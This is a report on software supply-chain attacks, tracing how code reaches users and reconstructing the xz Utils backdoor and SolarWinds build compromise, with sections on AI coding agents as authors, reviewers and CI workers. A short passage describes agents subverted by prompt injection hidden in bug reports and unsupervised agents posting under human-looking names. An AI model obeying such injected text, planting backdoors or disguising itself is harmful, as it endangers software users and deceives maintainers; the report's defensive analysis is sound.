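# Lessons from xz and SolarWinds for AI agents committing to shared codebases

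## How does shared code get from a contributor to its users?

A software supply-chain attack harms the users of a program by tampering with its code, its dependencies (the outside pieces of code it needs to build or run), its build or its delivery. Such attacks are possible because there is very little software that one person or company writes alone. A company that sells a payroll program, for example, writes the payroll part but uses code from public projects to read dates, compress files and open network connections. Volunteers run many of these projects, and anyone may read and copy the source code or propose changes to it.

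Two cases dominate discussion of software supply-chain attacks. In 2020, investigators found that SolarWinds, which sells network-management software, had shipped signed updates that intruders had altered during the build. In 2024, an engineer found that a trusted maintainer of xz Utils, a set of compression tools common on Linux systems, had planted a backdoor in it. AI systems now write a good deal of shared code and also review it. Working out which lessons from the two cases apply to them requires knowing roughly how code normally gets from a contributor to users.

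### One bug fix, from proposal to update

Suppose a small library for reading image files crashes on empty files, and a user finds a two-line fix. The user copies the project's repository, which holds the source code and its history, edits the copy and records the change as a commit. At this stage nobody has to trust anyone, and nobody checks the change or who made it. The name and email address on the commit are whatever the user typed into the version-control program's settings.

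Next the user opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can merge or refuse. A maintainer is someone authorized to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. The project's servers usually run its automated tests on the proposal, which is called continuous integration. This already requires some trust, because the servers execute a stranger's code and may hold passwords and access keys. Many projects require a maintainer to approve the test run first.

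Then someone reads the change and checks whatever they think to check. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research finding that modern reviews tend to be light, with brief discussion, few reviewers and quick approval. A two-line change that seems to match its description may get a minute of review.

Merging code requires write access, which takes far more trust than accepting one bug fix, because a maintainer can often add commits that no second person reads. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* describes two extremes in how projects grant this access. In the early years of npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, developers shared write access casually, and a popular 2013 blog post recommended giving it to anyone who sent a pull request. Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, is much stricter.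 Newcomers have to study its manual and find a mentor, and an existing maintainer must confirm who they are face to face.

The fix is now in the repository, but users don't have it yet. When the maintainer publishes a new version, the source goes out as a release archive, and people downstream trust that the archive matches the repository. The two can differ, which mattered in the xz case. A build then turns the source into files that a computer can run, and at this point users are trusting machines rather than people. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for securing this route, distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the code is what the project intended to accept, that the expected process took place, and that nobody has modified the code since. Build integrity means that the files came from that source and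 those dependencies, by the project's own recipe. The bug fix could have perfect source integrity and still reach users alongside code that an intruder added during the build, as happened to SolarWinds' customers.

Linux users usually get a project's software through a distribution such as Ubuntu. A packager adapts the project's release archive and uploads it with a digital signature, which anyone can check against the packager's public key. Ubuntu then automatically checks that the signature is valid, the key belongs to someone with permission to upload, the checksums (short fingerprints of the files) match, and the upload is source code. It compiles the package on its own build machines, publishes it, and signs the file used to verify the whole package archive. The packager's signature stays with the source package, so anyone can later trace an upload to a named Ubuntu developer.

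The last check happens on the user's computer. The update program verifies the archive's signature, uses it to verify the list of packages, and uses the list to verify the package itself. This protects against tampering on the way to the user, but not against someone who takes over the signing server or key. It also doesn't test whether the code is harmless. The manual of APT, the update program on Debian and Ubuntu, says that trusting an archive means trusting the people who run it, and that its packages could still contain malicious code. If a harmful line gets past the one person who read the pull request, every later signature check will still pass.

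SLSA lists a real attack for most points along the route, with the control that could have helped:

| Point on the route | What happened | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and review | A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a commit that redirected funds | Review by a second person |
| Source hosting | Attackers broke into the PHP language's own code server and added two commits | A better-protected server |
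| Build | Intruders altered SolarWinds' software during each build | A hardened build platform |
| Publication | Attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file for Codecov, a testing service | Provenance, meaning evidence of what source and builder a file came from |
| Choice of package | Someone uploaded a malicious package with a name close to that of Browserify, a JavaScript tool | Nothing in SLSA directly |

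### How one volunteer's library reaches millions of machines

Many developers skip the distribution and publish straight to a registry such as npm, where users can install a package with a single command. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) explains that this command also fetches all of the package's transitive dependencies, which are the packages it needs, the packages those need, and so on. So if a popular web framework uses the image library, everyone who installs the framework also gets the library, and most of them never see its name. A place in a distribution's standard installation has the same effect, so one volunteer's code can reach millions of machines without anyone deciding that it should.

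The number of maintainers doesn't grow to match. The blog Open Source Security (2025) reported that about 7 million of the 11.8 million open-source projects in a public catalogue have a single maintainer. The catalogue has no figure for another 4 million. Even among the roughly 13,000 npm packages with over a million downloads a month, about half had one maintainer.

Wide use doesn't guarantee funding either. The library libxml2 is widely used for reading XML files. The Linux news site LWN reported in 2025 that the library's maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, was spending several hours a week on security problems as an unpaid volunteer. The project seems to have received about $11,000 in all, most of it from one Google donation.

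The route above has a separate contributor, reviewer and packager. In a one-person project, the same volunteer writes the code, merges it and publishes the release. The next person who could object is the packager at a distribution, if the library goes through one at all.

### Where coding agents enter

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, runs commands and makes changes over many steps with little supervision. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes it as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running the tests, and the harness carries it out and returns the result, until the task is complete. Earlier tools left more to the person. According to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), autocomplete suggests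 the next line while someone types, an assistant writes a function on request, and an agent takes on a whole feature or bug report and can finish by opening the pull request itself.

Agents are already common, though much more so in some projects than in others. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of them in about 72% of projects created after August 2025, against 26% of older ones. Many of the new projects are themselves AI tools, so the higher figure says little about the older, less active libraries that other software depends on. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) counted commits instead. In projects with at least one commit that could be attributed to AI, the AI share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The true share is higher, since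 some agents commit under the developer's own name and leave no other trace.

An agent could take any of several roles in the bug-fix story, most obviously the author's. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, sells an agent called Copilot. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the cloud version can pick up a bug report, work in a temporary environment behind a firewall and open a pull request.

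An agent can also review changes. Until recently such reviews were only advisory, but since September 2026 administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count toward the number a repository requires before a merge, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is in preview and off by default. If a project turns it on and requires only one approval, it can merge a change that no second person has read.

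The choice of dependencies probably deserves more attention than it gets. An agent that needs a library usually picks one itself, along with a version. Sharma and colleagues gave two agents 60 tasks that never mentioned a dependency. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of valid runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Neither agent ever declared an outdated version of an npm or Python package, mostly because they used tools that look up the newest release. For GitHub Actions, the reusable steps of GitHub's automation system, they wrote version numbers from memory, and these were always outdated.

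Finally, an agent can work inside the automation that tests and builds a project. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) found such agents in the history of 6,345 of about 197,000 active repositories, or roughly 3%. They mostly reviewed changes (38% of workflows) or sorted incoming reports (34%), and only about 6% wrote code. Such an agent runs with the project's permissions while reading text from strangers. Among workflows that an issue or comment can start, 85% limit who may start them, but only 19% specify what the agent's access token allows.

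Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests from 2025, but much of that share probably comes from projects that review very little of anything. In repositories where they could compare agents with humans, 29% of the agents' pull requests went without review, against 35% of the humans'. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked merged agent pull requests and saw the share with no human review fall from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the human level of about 14% by early 2026. But for 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as an author checking their own work.

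When a repository requires approvals for a change, the person who asked Copilot to make it can't supply one, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that the agent's commits carry the name of the developer who assigned the task, and that the agent ignores comments from anyone without write access. By default, GitHub also treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so the project's automation doesn't run on Copilot's changes until a human approves it. Administrators have been able to turn off this requirement since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

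All of these rules depend on the agent being supervised, meaning that a developer asked for the change and answers for it. Other agents run their own accounts. They find projects, open pull requests and reply to reviewers without anyone requesting the particular change, and a maintainer may not know who, if anyone, is supervising them. Maintainers can't tell the two kinds apart by account name alone. Copilot posts under a bot's name but works for a named developer, while an unsupervised agent can post under a name that looks like a person's.

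### Victim, vector or detector

Suppose the two-line fix contains a third line that lets an outsider in, and an agent was involved. The agent is a victim if outsiders subverted it or its tools, for example by hiding instructions in the bug report it read, a technique called prompt injection. It is a vector if it submitted the line, whether on its user's orders or on its own initiative. It is a detector if it helped someone find the line.

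A subverted agent can be both victim and vector, because it can go on to spread the harm. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, point out that agents run commands and install dependencies on machines where developers hold broad privileges, so a compromised agent can give attackers a way into production systems and introduce tampered dependencies. This report counts such agents as victims, however far the damage spreads, because controlling what an agent reads and can access helps against subversion but does little against a user who wants to add a backdoor.

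### Backdoors and vulnerabilities

A backdoor is code that someone adds on purpose to provide hidden access. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and it is usually an accident. The two can look identical in the code, since a programmer may leave out a check by mistake or on purpose. They differ in intent, and most evidence of intent lies outside the code, in who submitted it and how they argued for it.

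Evidence about whether agents make mistakes does not settle whether they sabotage code, or the reverse, though people often use it that way. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared dependency changes across 2,807 popular repositories and found that agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of selections, more often than humans did. That is a reason to check agents' choices, but not evidence that agents plant backdoors. Khosravani and Mockus found that, in files where humans later fixed a bug, the commit just before the fix came from an agent less often than the agents' share of commits would predict. This counts against the idea that agents make more mistakes than people, but the study would not detect a backdoor that nobody has noticed, because it never gets a bug fix.

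Software can change during the build or at publication, after a scan of its source has found no vulnerabilities, which is why SLSA argues that scanning is not enough. Sharma and colleagues built their tool to force agents to follow the standard advice and use the latest release of every dependency. This is sound for known vulnerabilities, because the newest version has the fixes. But the xz backdoor was in the newest releases, and SolarWinds' customers got theirs by installing an update.

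## How did the xz backdoor get in, and how was it found?

XZ Utils is built around a compression library called liblzma. Lasse Collin helped design its file format between 2005 and 2008 and had maintained the project largely alone since 2009, as an unpaid hobby. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) reconstructed the project's history from 1,020 commits and 307 mailing-list messages, and put the number of active people in its chat channel at about ten.

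The attacker used xz's compression library, liblzma, to target OpenSSH, the usual way to log in to a Linux server remotely. OpenSSH doesn't need liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified its server to work with systemd, which starts and stops services. That change made liblzma an indirect dependency, so whoever controlled xz could interfere with logins on those systems. The backdoor would have let the holder of a specific private key run commands on them without logging in.

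In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the engineer Russ Cox used mostly public emails and commits to reconstruct how the attacker gained that control.

### Two years of useful work

On 29 October 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent its first patch to the xz mailing list, adding a settings file for text editors. A month later, the account sent a fix for an apparent problem with reproducing the project's builds. Collin merged the account's first commit, which added some missing checks to the library, on 7 February 2022. Cox considers these early patches harmless even in retrospect, and *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports no known malicious content in them.

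The account behind the xz backdoor made its first known commit in 2021 to a different library, libarchive, where it replaced a function with a less secure one, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. Nobody noticed at the time. The change might have been a trial run, but programmers also make that kind of mistake by accident.

The Jia Tan account kept contributing for more than two years. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 of its patches across several projects. After the backdoor was discovered, Collin reviewed nearly three years of the account's commits to xz. Przymus and Durieux report that eight were malicious. Most of the legitimate-seeming contributions are still in the source code, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025).

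Przymus and Durieux labelled every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translations than code. Such changes keep an account visibly active, and reviewers rarely examine them closely. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches reasonably well, and later answered questions and announced releases.

A maintainer who checked Jia Tan's record in 2022 would have found good work. The record accurately reflected the quality of the code but didn't show what Jia Tan would do with more access, a gap that matters more if an agent can build such a record with little effort. Przymus and Durieux list some signs that look suspicious in hindsight, such as fast-growing expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project. But they concede that keen, honest newcomers show the same signs, and a project that treats all of them as suspects will lose most of them.

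### Pressure on one tired maintainer

On 22 April 2022 an account called Jigar Kumar complained that Collin hadn't merged one of Jia Tan's patches. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," Kumar wrote, though Collin had already accepted four from Jia Tan. On 19 May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised the same day for being slow. He wrote that his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan, who had been helping him off the list, might have a bigger role in future.

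The messages got harsher in June. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer, and that Collin had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin replied the next day, "I haven't lost interest but my ability to care has been fairly limited." He said this was mostly because of long-term mental health problems, and added that xz was an unpaid hobby project. A week later, Kumar accused him of choking the project. On 21 June, Ens wrote that he was sorry about Collin's mental health, but that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was in progress.

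Cox lists seven messages from these two accounts over two months and concludes that the pressure worked. The order of events only partly supports him. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, after one complaint and one fairly polite question, so overwork might have led him to the same decision without any campaign. The later emails probably made it harder for him to take his time.

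It's hard to see how xz's maintainer could have recognised a campaign from inside. Andres Freund, the engineer who later found the backdoor, is an open-source maintainer himself. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he described guilt-inducing emails as a maintainer's "bread and butter", but called pressure to give up control a big warning flag. In DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor*, Aeva Black of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, instead advises caution when a stranger seems too eager for commit access. That advice would have been hard to apply to xz, because Jia Tan never asks for access in Cox's timeline; Kumar and Ens do. Freund's warning fits the case better because it concerns the demand to give up control rather than the person who would receive it.

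A maintainer who heeds the warning still has too much work and nobody to share it with. Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues in the same DFRLab discussion that overburdened maintainers have less time to vet collaborators and more reason to accept them. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says there that volunteer communities would find the background checks an employer might use neither affordable nor socially acceptable.

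### From helper to publisher of releases

Collin gave up control gradually. By 27 September 2022 Jia Tan was writing to the mailing list about plans for version 5.4.0, and on 28 October the account joined the project's organisation on GitHub. On 30 November Collin changed the address for bug reports from his own to one that reached them both, and named Jia Tan as a maintainer in the project's documentation. Jia Tan merged a batch of commits directly into the repository on 30 December, so the account had commit access by then.

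In 2023 Jia Tan also took over publishing releases. Collin built version 5.4.1 on 11 January, and Jia Tan built 5.4.2 on 18 March. Two days later Jia Tan changed the contact details at OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs, so that its xz bug reports would go to Jia Tan. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, which gave the account control of the site.

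According to Collin's page, *xz backdoor* (2024), only he ever had access to the older website and the repositories on his own server, and Jia Tan could reach only what was on GitHub. But the project published its releases on GitHub, so the restriction didn't protect users.

A third account contributed to the preparation, perhaps innocently. In June 2023 someone using the name Hans Jansen sent patches that made a routine calculation faster, and they were merged after Collin reworked them. The backdoor later relied on the feature they introduced, though Cox accepts that the change could have been a genuine improvement. He is more suspicious of the account than of the code, because Jansen returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version and otherwise has no internet presence.

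By then Jia Tan was gaining standing beyond xz. On 20 March 2024, Collin sent the Linux developers patches that would have listed Jia Tan beside him as a maintainer of the compression code there. Collin was updating old references to himself as the only maintainer, and Cox sees no sign that he meant any harm.

Black and Robinson disagree about whether to call the attack an "insider threat". Black objects to the label because guidance on insiders is about trusted people whose behaviour changes, while Jia Tan began as an outsider with a hidden purpose. Robinson also prefers to call it social engineering, but adds that the account became the ultimate insider once Jia Tan was a maintainer. The two views suggest different defences. Careful vetting of new maintainers could have helped in 2022, but by 2024 only a check that also applied to existing maintainers could have stopped the release.

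### Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan merged part of the backdoor into the repository. The next day Jia Tan built, signed and published version 5.6.0.

The part of the backdoor in the repository was hidden inside test files. A compression library is tested on many strange and damaged files, which reviewers don't read as they would code. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's documentation had explained that many of these files were made by hand and had no better source than the files themselves, so a few more drew no attention.

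The other part never entered the repository. Freund (2024) reported in his disclosure message, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that it was present only in the release archives, not in the source downloads that GitHub appears to generate directly from the repository. Without this part the test files did nothing, which is why Collin later felt able to leave them in the project's history. So a volunteer could have read every commit without seeing the whole backdoor.

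Noticing that the archive differed from the repository would not have been enough to catch the change, because maintainers normally add some automatically generated files when they package a release, and the altered file was of a kind that belongs there. Someone had to compare it with the standard version of the same file, and apparently nobody did. Evidence of how the archive was made, or an independent attempt to rebuild it, might have exposed the change. The signatures did not help, because Jia Tan had signed both archives and the signatures correctly showed that they came from an authorised maintainer.

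Packagers at the distributions could have objected next, and Jia Tan lobbied them. Richard Jones of Red Hat, Fedora's main sponsor, told Fedora's developers that Jia Tan had been "very insistent" in emails that they should update (Jones, 2024). He thought it very unlikely that they would have found the problem even after days of inspecting the archive.

From 4 March, a bug in the backdoor caused errors for users of Red Hat's distributions in Valgrind, a tool that looks for mistakes in how programs use memory. Jones and his colleagues reported the errors to the maintainer, Jia Tan, as packagers are supposed to do. This normal bug reporting helped the attacker test the backdoor. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix. The real fix came on 9 March, when Jia Tan quietly replaced the backdoor files and released version 5.6.1.

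Fedora 40, which was about to enter beta, avoided a working backdoor by accident. While waiting for the fix, its packagers had turned off the optional feature that seemed to cause the errors. Jones explains that this also disabled the backdoor, and that the beta freeze then kept Fedora 40 on that build. Fedora's development version moved to 5.6.1 with the feature turned back on.

Jia Tan and others kept urging Linux distributions to adopt the new release. On 25 March the Jansen account asked Debian to update to 5.6.1, and more accounts with no other trace online supported the request. Debian updated on 27 March. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

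### How Freund found it

The backdoor slowed rejected logins by about half a second, but that delay isn't what started Freund looking. He measured it later, when he needed a quick way to tell whether the backdoor was active, and found that a rejected login took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. In the popular version of the story, he became suspicious because he noticed the slower logins. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, he went along with the host's description of that part as a myth.

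Freund works at Microsoft on PostgreSQL, an open-source database. He was trying to measure a very small difference in its speed, so he needed an otherwise idle machine, but the SSH server kept using the processor. Automated scanners on the internet were routinely trying to log in with invalid usernames, but rejecting them should take almost no processor time. He ran a profiler, which records where a program spends its time. It traced the activity to liblzma but couldn't identify the functions that were running.

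Freund then remembered an odd warning from around 27 February, when some of PostgreSQL's automated tests had begun to fail after a software update. He had looked into it, got stuck in xz's confusing build scripts, and suppressed the warning, hoping the next version would fix it. He isn't sure he would have found the backdoor in March without that first attempt.

Freund first suspected Debian's package, because the problem went away when he built xz from the project's repository, so he sent a preliminary report to Debian's security team. Red Hat dates that email to 27 March and Cox to 28 March. He then found the backdoor in the project's release archive. He thought it possible that someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, but less likely than Jia Tan being involved, because the account had been discussing its "fixes" on several lists. He therefore reported the backdoor to a private mailing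 list where distributions share security problems, instead of to xz's maintainers as people normally would.

Red Hat gave the backdoor the identifier CVE-2024-3094. CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, normally excludes malicious software, but Red Hat decided that a case this serious needed a name everyone could use. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in XZ Utils* (2024) records a severity score of 10 out of 10. Red Hat and CISA brought 48 organisations into a confidential effort to work out who was affected, and Freund published his findings on 29 March.

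Finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences," Andres Freund wrote in a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024). He had turned off a feature that briefly speeds up the processor so that his measurements would be steadier, and this lengthened the bursts of processor activity that led him to the backdoor. He might not have noticed them at all if a web browser had been open.

The attacker may also have been in a hurry. Developers of systemd had been discussing since late January how to load fewer libraries, and on 5 March they accepted a change that would have cut the link between OpenSSH and liblzma. Freund suspects that the attacker saw this coming and released the backdoor before it was ready, though the only evidence is the timing. With more time, he says, the attacker might have removed the slowness, and then he wouldn't have noticed anything. Przymus and Durieux suggest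 that the attacker was aiming for the next releases of Red Hat and Debian, and both explanations could be true.

The discovery took skill and persistence as well as luck. Many engineers would have ignored a few bursts of processor use, but Freund had worked on operating systems, libraries and databases, and he kept going when his first explanations failed. He could also read the source of everything involved. Tobie Langel, a consultant and board member of the OpenJS Foundation, argues in DFRLab's discussion that Freund could never have carried out the investigation on proprietary software. Scott is more worried by how often security depends on one outstanding analyst. He points out that the old argument that many eyes will find every bug works only if people are actually looking.

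Automated tests had produced warnings twice, at Fedora and at PostgreSQL, both times within about two weeks of the release. The Fedora packagers reported the error to the attacker, and Freund silenced the warning at PostgreSQL. Both responses were sensible because the warnings looked like ordinary bugs. Getting a warning was therefore less difficult than having someone with the time and stubbornness to trace it to its cause.

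### Which systems had already shipped it

Version 5.6.0 had been public for just under five weeks and had mostly reached people who run test versions or want the newest software. The table combines CERT-EU's list of affected systems with dates from Cox, Meissner's *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library* (2024), and a Kali Linux notice.

| System | Exposure in 2024 |
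|---|---|
| Debian unstable | From 26 February |
| Debian testing | From 5 March |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | 7 to 28 March |
| Kali Linux, a distribution for security testing | 26 to 29 March |
| Fedora Rawhide, the development version | Still present on 29 March |
| Fedora 40 beta | Had 5.6.0, but with the backdoor apparently disabled |
| Arch Linux | Had the altered release, but its SSH server didn't load liblzma |

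The release also reached Homebrew and pkgsrc, two tools for installing software, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*. The systems that most companies use on their servers did not include it. Red Hat (2024) stated that no version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux was affected, and *Debian Security Advisory DSA-5649-1* (Bonaccorso, 2024) stated that no stable version of Debian was known to be affected.

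On 28 March, Debian went back to an older version of xz, and Arch began building xz from the repository instead of the release archive. Two days later, Debian shut down its build machines to reinstall them, in case the backdoor had spread. Red Hat reinstalled all of its own machines that had run an affected version of Fedora. GitHub suspended both Jia Tan's and Collin's accounts, then restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin published clean releases on 29 May.

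Nobody is known to have used the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux found no sign that anyone had, and Black reported that CISA had seen no resulting break-ins. These findings are reassuring about those few weeks, but the use of a backdoor that only one key can open would leave little for outsiders to notice.

### Who was behind it

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The name is presumably a pseudonym, and CNCF writes of a "malicious actor or actors" because the account could have belonged to one person or a team. Security researcher Dave Aitel has suggested that the operation resembles the work of APT29, which many believe is part of Russian foreign intelligence. The resemblance is weak evidence, because attackers outside Russia can also be patient and skilled.

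Alejandro Colomar tried to work out from the times of Jia Tan's commits who the account might work for. He then found a mistake in his analysis, which he acknowledged in an exchange with Bachmeyer (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*. Commit times are poor evidence because they come from the clock on the committer's computer, which the committer can change.

The complaining accounts may well have been sockpuppets, fake accounts posing as independent people. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of their email addresses appear nowhere else online, not even in data leaked from hacked websites. They also stopped writing to the xz list once Jia Tan's promotion was under way. Cox thinks someone probably created them to push Collin, and Black calls them "possibly fake". Przymus and Durieux noticed that six of the eight new people who posted to the list in 2022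 were active only in that period, but they found no direct link between Jia Tan and the other accounts. Some real people do use a new address for each mailing list, complain about a slow project and leave. It would be quite a coincidence if two of them wanted exactly what the attacker needed, but the public evidence doesn't rule that out.

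## How was SolarWinds compromised when its source repository was clean?

Much more is publicly known about who attacked SolarWinds than about Jia Tan. According to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the federal government confirmed that the attacker was Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* attributes the campaign to APT29, the group that xz reminded Aitel of.

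The SolarWinds attackers didn't need a maintainer to promote them, because they broke into the company's network. There they altered one of its products, Orion, while the company's machines were building it. Administrators use Orion to monitor and manage the computers on a network. It connects to many of them, so a backdoor in it gives an intruder a very good starting position. Investigators call that backdoor SUNBURST. A separate tool, SUNSPOT, inserted it into the builds.

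### From the break-in to the update

By May 2021 SolarWinds had evidence that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before October 2019. The company's first published timeline, in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, begins in September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) gives the day as 4 September. People still quote that later date for the break-in.

*The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (Zetter, 2023) gives the most detailed account, drawing on interviews with many of the investigators. In the earliest known intrusion, on 30 January 2019, the intruders used an employee's remote-access account. The next day they copied 129 source code repositories, and on 12 March they reached the build environment. SolarWinds doesn't know how they first got in, or whether they had been in before January, because its logs don't go back far enough.

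The intruders then stayed away for six months. When they returned in September, they moved easily around a build system that a newly hired engineer could take months to learn. Investigators wondered whether an employee had helped them, but found no evidence. The intruders may have built a copy of the system to practise on.

In October 2019, the intruders did a trial run by adding harmless code to an Orion release, apparently to see whether it would reach customers unnoticed, which it did. They deployed SUNSPOT on about 20 February 2020, and SolarWinds shipped updates containing the backdoor between March and June. The intruders removed SUNSPOT in June, but customers had already installed the backdoor, which no longer depended on anything at SolarWinds and went undiscovered for another six months.

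### What the developers saw

SolarWinds hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help investigate, and CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how the tool worked. The tool waited on the build system until an Orion build began, replaced one source file with a backdoored version, and restored the original after the build finished. Its makers took care not to break the build, since a failure would have sent a developer looking for the cause.

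A SolarWinds developer who read the repository on any day in 2020 would have found only the company's own code. In SLSA's terms, the attack compromised Orion's build integrity but not its source integrity, so requiring a second reviewer on every change or scanning the repository would not have helped.

Build machines were also easy targets. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told SC Media in *Sunspot malware scoured servers for SolarWinds builds that it could weaponize* that companies often leave security tools off these machines because the tools might slow builds down. He thought other attackers could easily copy the method if they understood the target's build system well enough. SolarWinds warned that its software build process was common throughout the industry.

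Investigators were lucky to find SUNSPOT. According to Zetter, SolarWinds built Orion on about 100 virtual machines that normally exist only until the build is done. Part of a build failed in February 2020, so the system saved a snapshot of the machine involved, and for some reason nobody deleted it. A SolarWinds engineer came across the snapshot in January 2021. David Cowen, who led KPMG's search, said that without it "we would have nothing".

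### What the signature proved

After each build, SolarWinds signed the result as usual and put it on its website. The valid signature showed that SolarWinds had signed the file and that nobody had changed it since. It couldn't show that the file came from the source code in the repository, because SolarWinds signed whatever its build system produced.

Even the specialists who found the backdoor trusted the signature too much at first. Zetter reports that they initially considered whether someone had stolen SolarWinds' certificate and used it to sign a fake file. They hardly considered that the genuine product had been compromised before SolarWinds signed it, because that seemed so far-fetched. Then one of them downloaded an Orion update from the company's website and found the backdoor inside.

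A reader commenting on the Krebs on Security article suggested that the signing system should reject any file that doesn't match the repository. That is the right aim, but it's hard to achieve because the signing system receives a compiled file, and the only dependable way to check that file against the source is to compile the source again somewhere else and compare the results. SolarWinds now does roughly this. It builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and compares the builds, an approach close to reproducible builds. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to escape detection. This defence would not have stopped Jia Tan, since three faithful builds from the xz release archive would all have included the backdoor.

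Cleanup was slow partly because SolarWinds had signed many of its other products with the same certificate. It had to revoke the certificate, then rebuild and re-sign them all, including those the intruders had never touched.

### How many customers did it reach?

Roughly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received a tainted update, but the attackers went on to break into far fewer. Press reports often give the larger figure as the number of victims. CISA, the FBI and two intelligence bodies already distinguished the two groups in their January *Joint Statement* (2021). A separate FBI statement and SolarWinds' May 2021 update gave figures for both groups.

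| Source | Received an affected update | Attackers went further |
|---|---|---|
| CISA and partner agencies | About 18,000 | A "much smaller number", including fewer than ten federal agencies |
| FBI | More than 16,000 | Nine federal agencies and fewer than 100 other organisations |
| SolarWinds | Up to 18,000 | Fewer than 100 customers |

SolarWinds based its figure of 18,000 customers on download records. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact the attackers. The company estimated its lower figure from a sample of network records. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, but the FBI's count is similar.

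Fewer than 100 organisations is a small number only when compared with 18,000. WIRED lists the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and Microsoft among those that the tainted software reached. The attackers could also have chosen other targets. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security firm FireEye, said at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that the updates had given them "a menu of 17,000 different companies". These figures don't cover the whole campaign, because the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, said that investigators had found further victims who didn't use SolarWinds' products.

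### How FireEye noticed

FireEye, which investigates break-ins mostly through its Mandiant division, was one of the organisations the attackers had picked. The first clue did not involve Orion. Mandia (2021) told two House committees, in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, that an alert in November 2020 showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye investigated anyway and found that the employee had not registered the phone.

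Zetter credits an analyst named Henna Parviz with noticing that the new phone had no number attached. Someone had used it to log in from Florida while the employee was logged in from his home state with his old phone.

FireEye assigned about 100 people to the investigation. On 8 December it announced the break-in, but did not yet know how the intruders had entered. After almost every other lead had run out, the earliest trace of the intruders was on a server running Orion. FireEye had no source code for Orion, so its analysts had to work backwards from the compiled program. The update contained 18,000 files, and Mandia told the senators that the analysis ran to more than a million lines of assembly code. He called the update "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". By Zetter's account, the analysts needed only about a day to find the file once they looked there. FireEye told SolarWinds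 on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

### Earlier warnings

In January 2021 SolarWinds disclosed that two earlier customer inquiries were probably related to the backdoor. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies but hadn't found the cause. It also didn't find the cause of the second, which came in November 2020. The company didn't name either customer.

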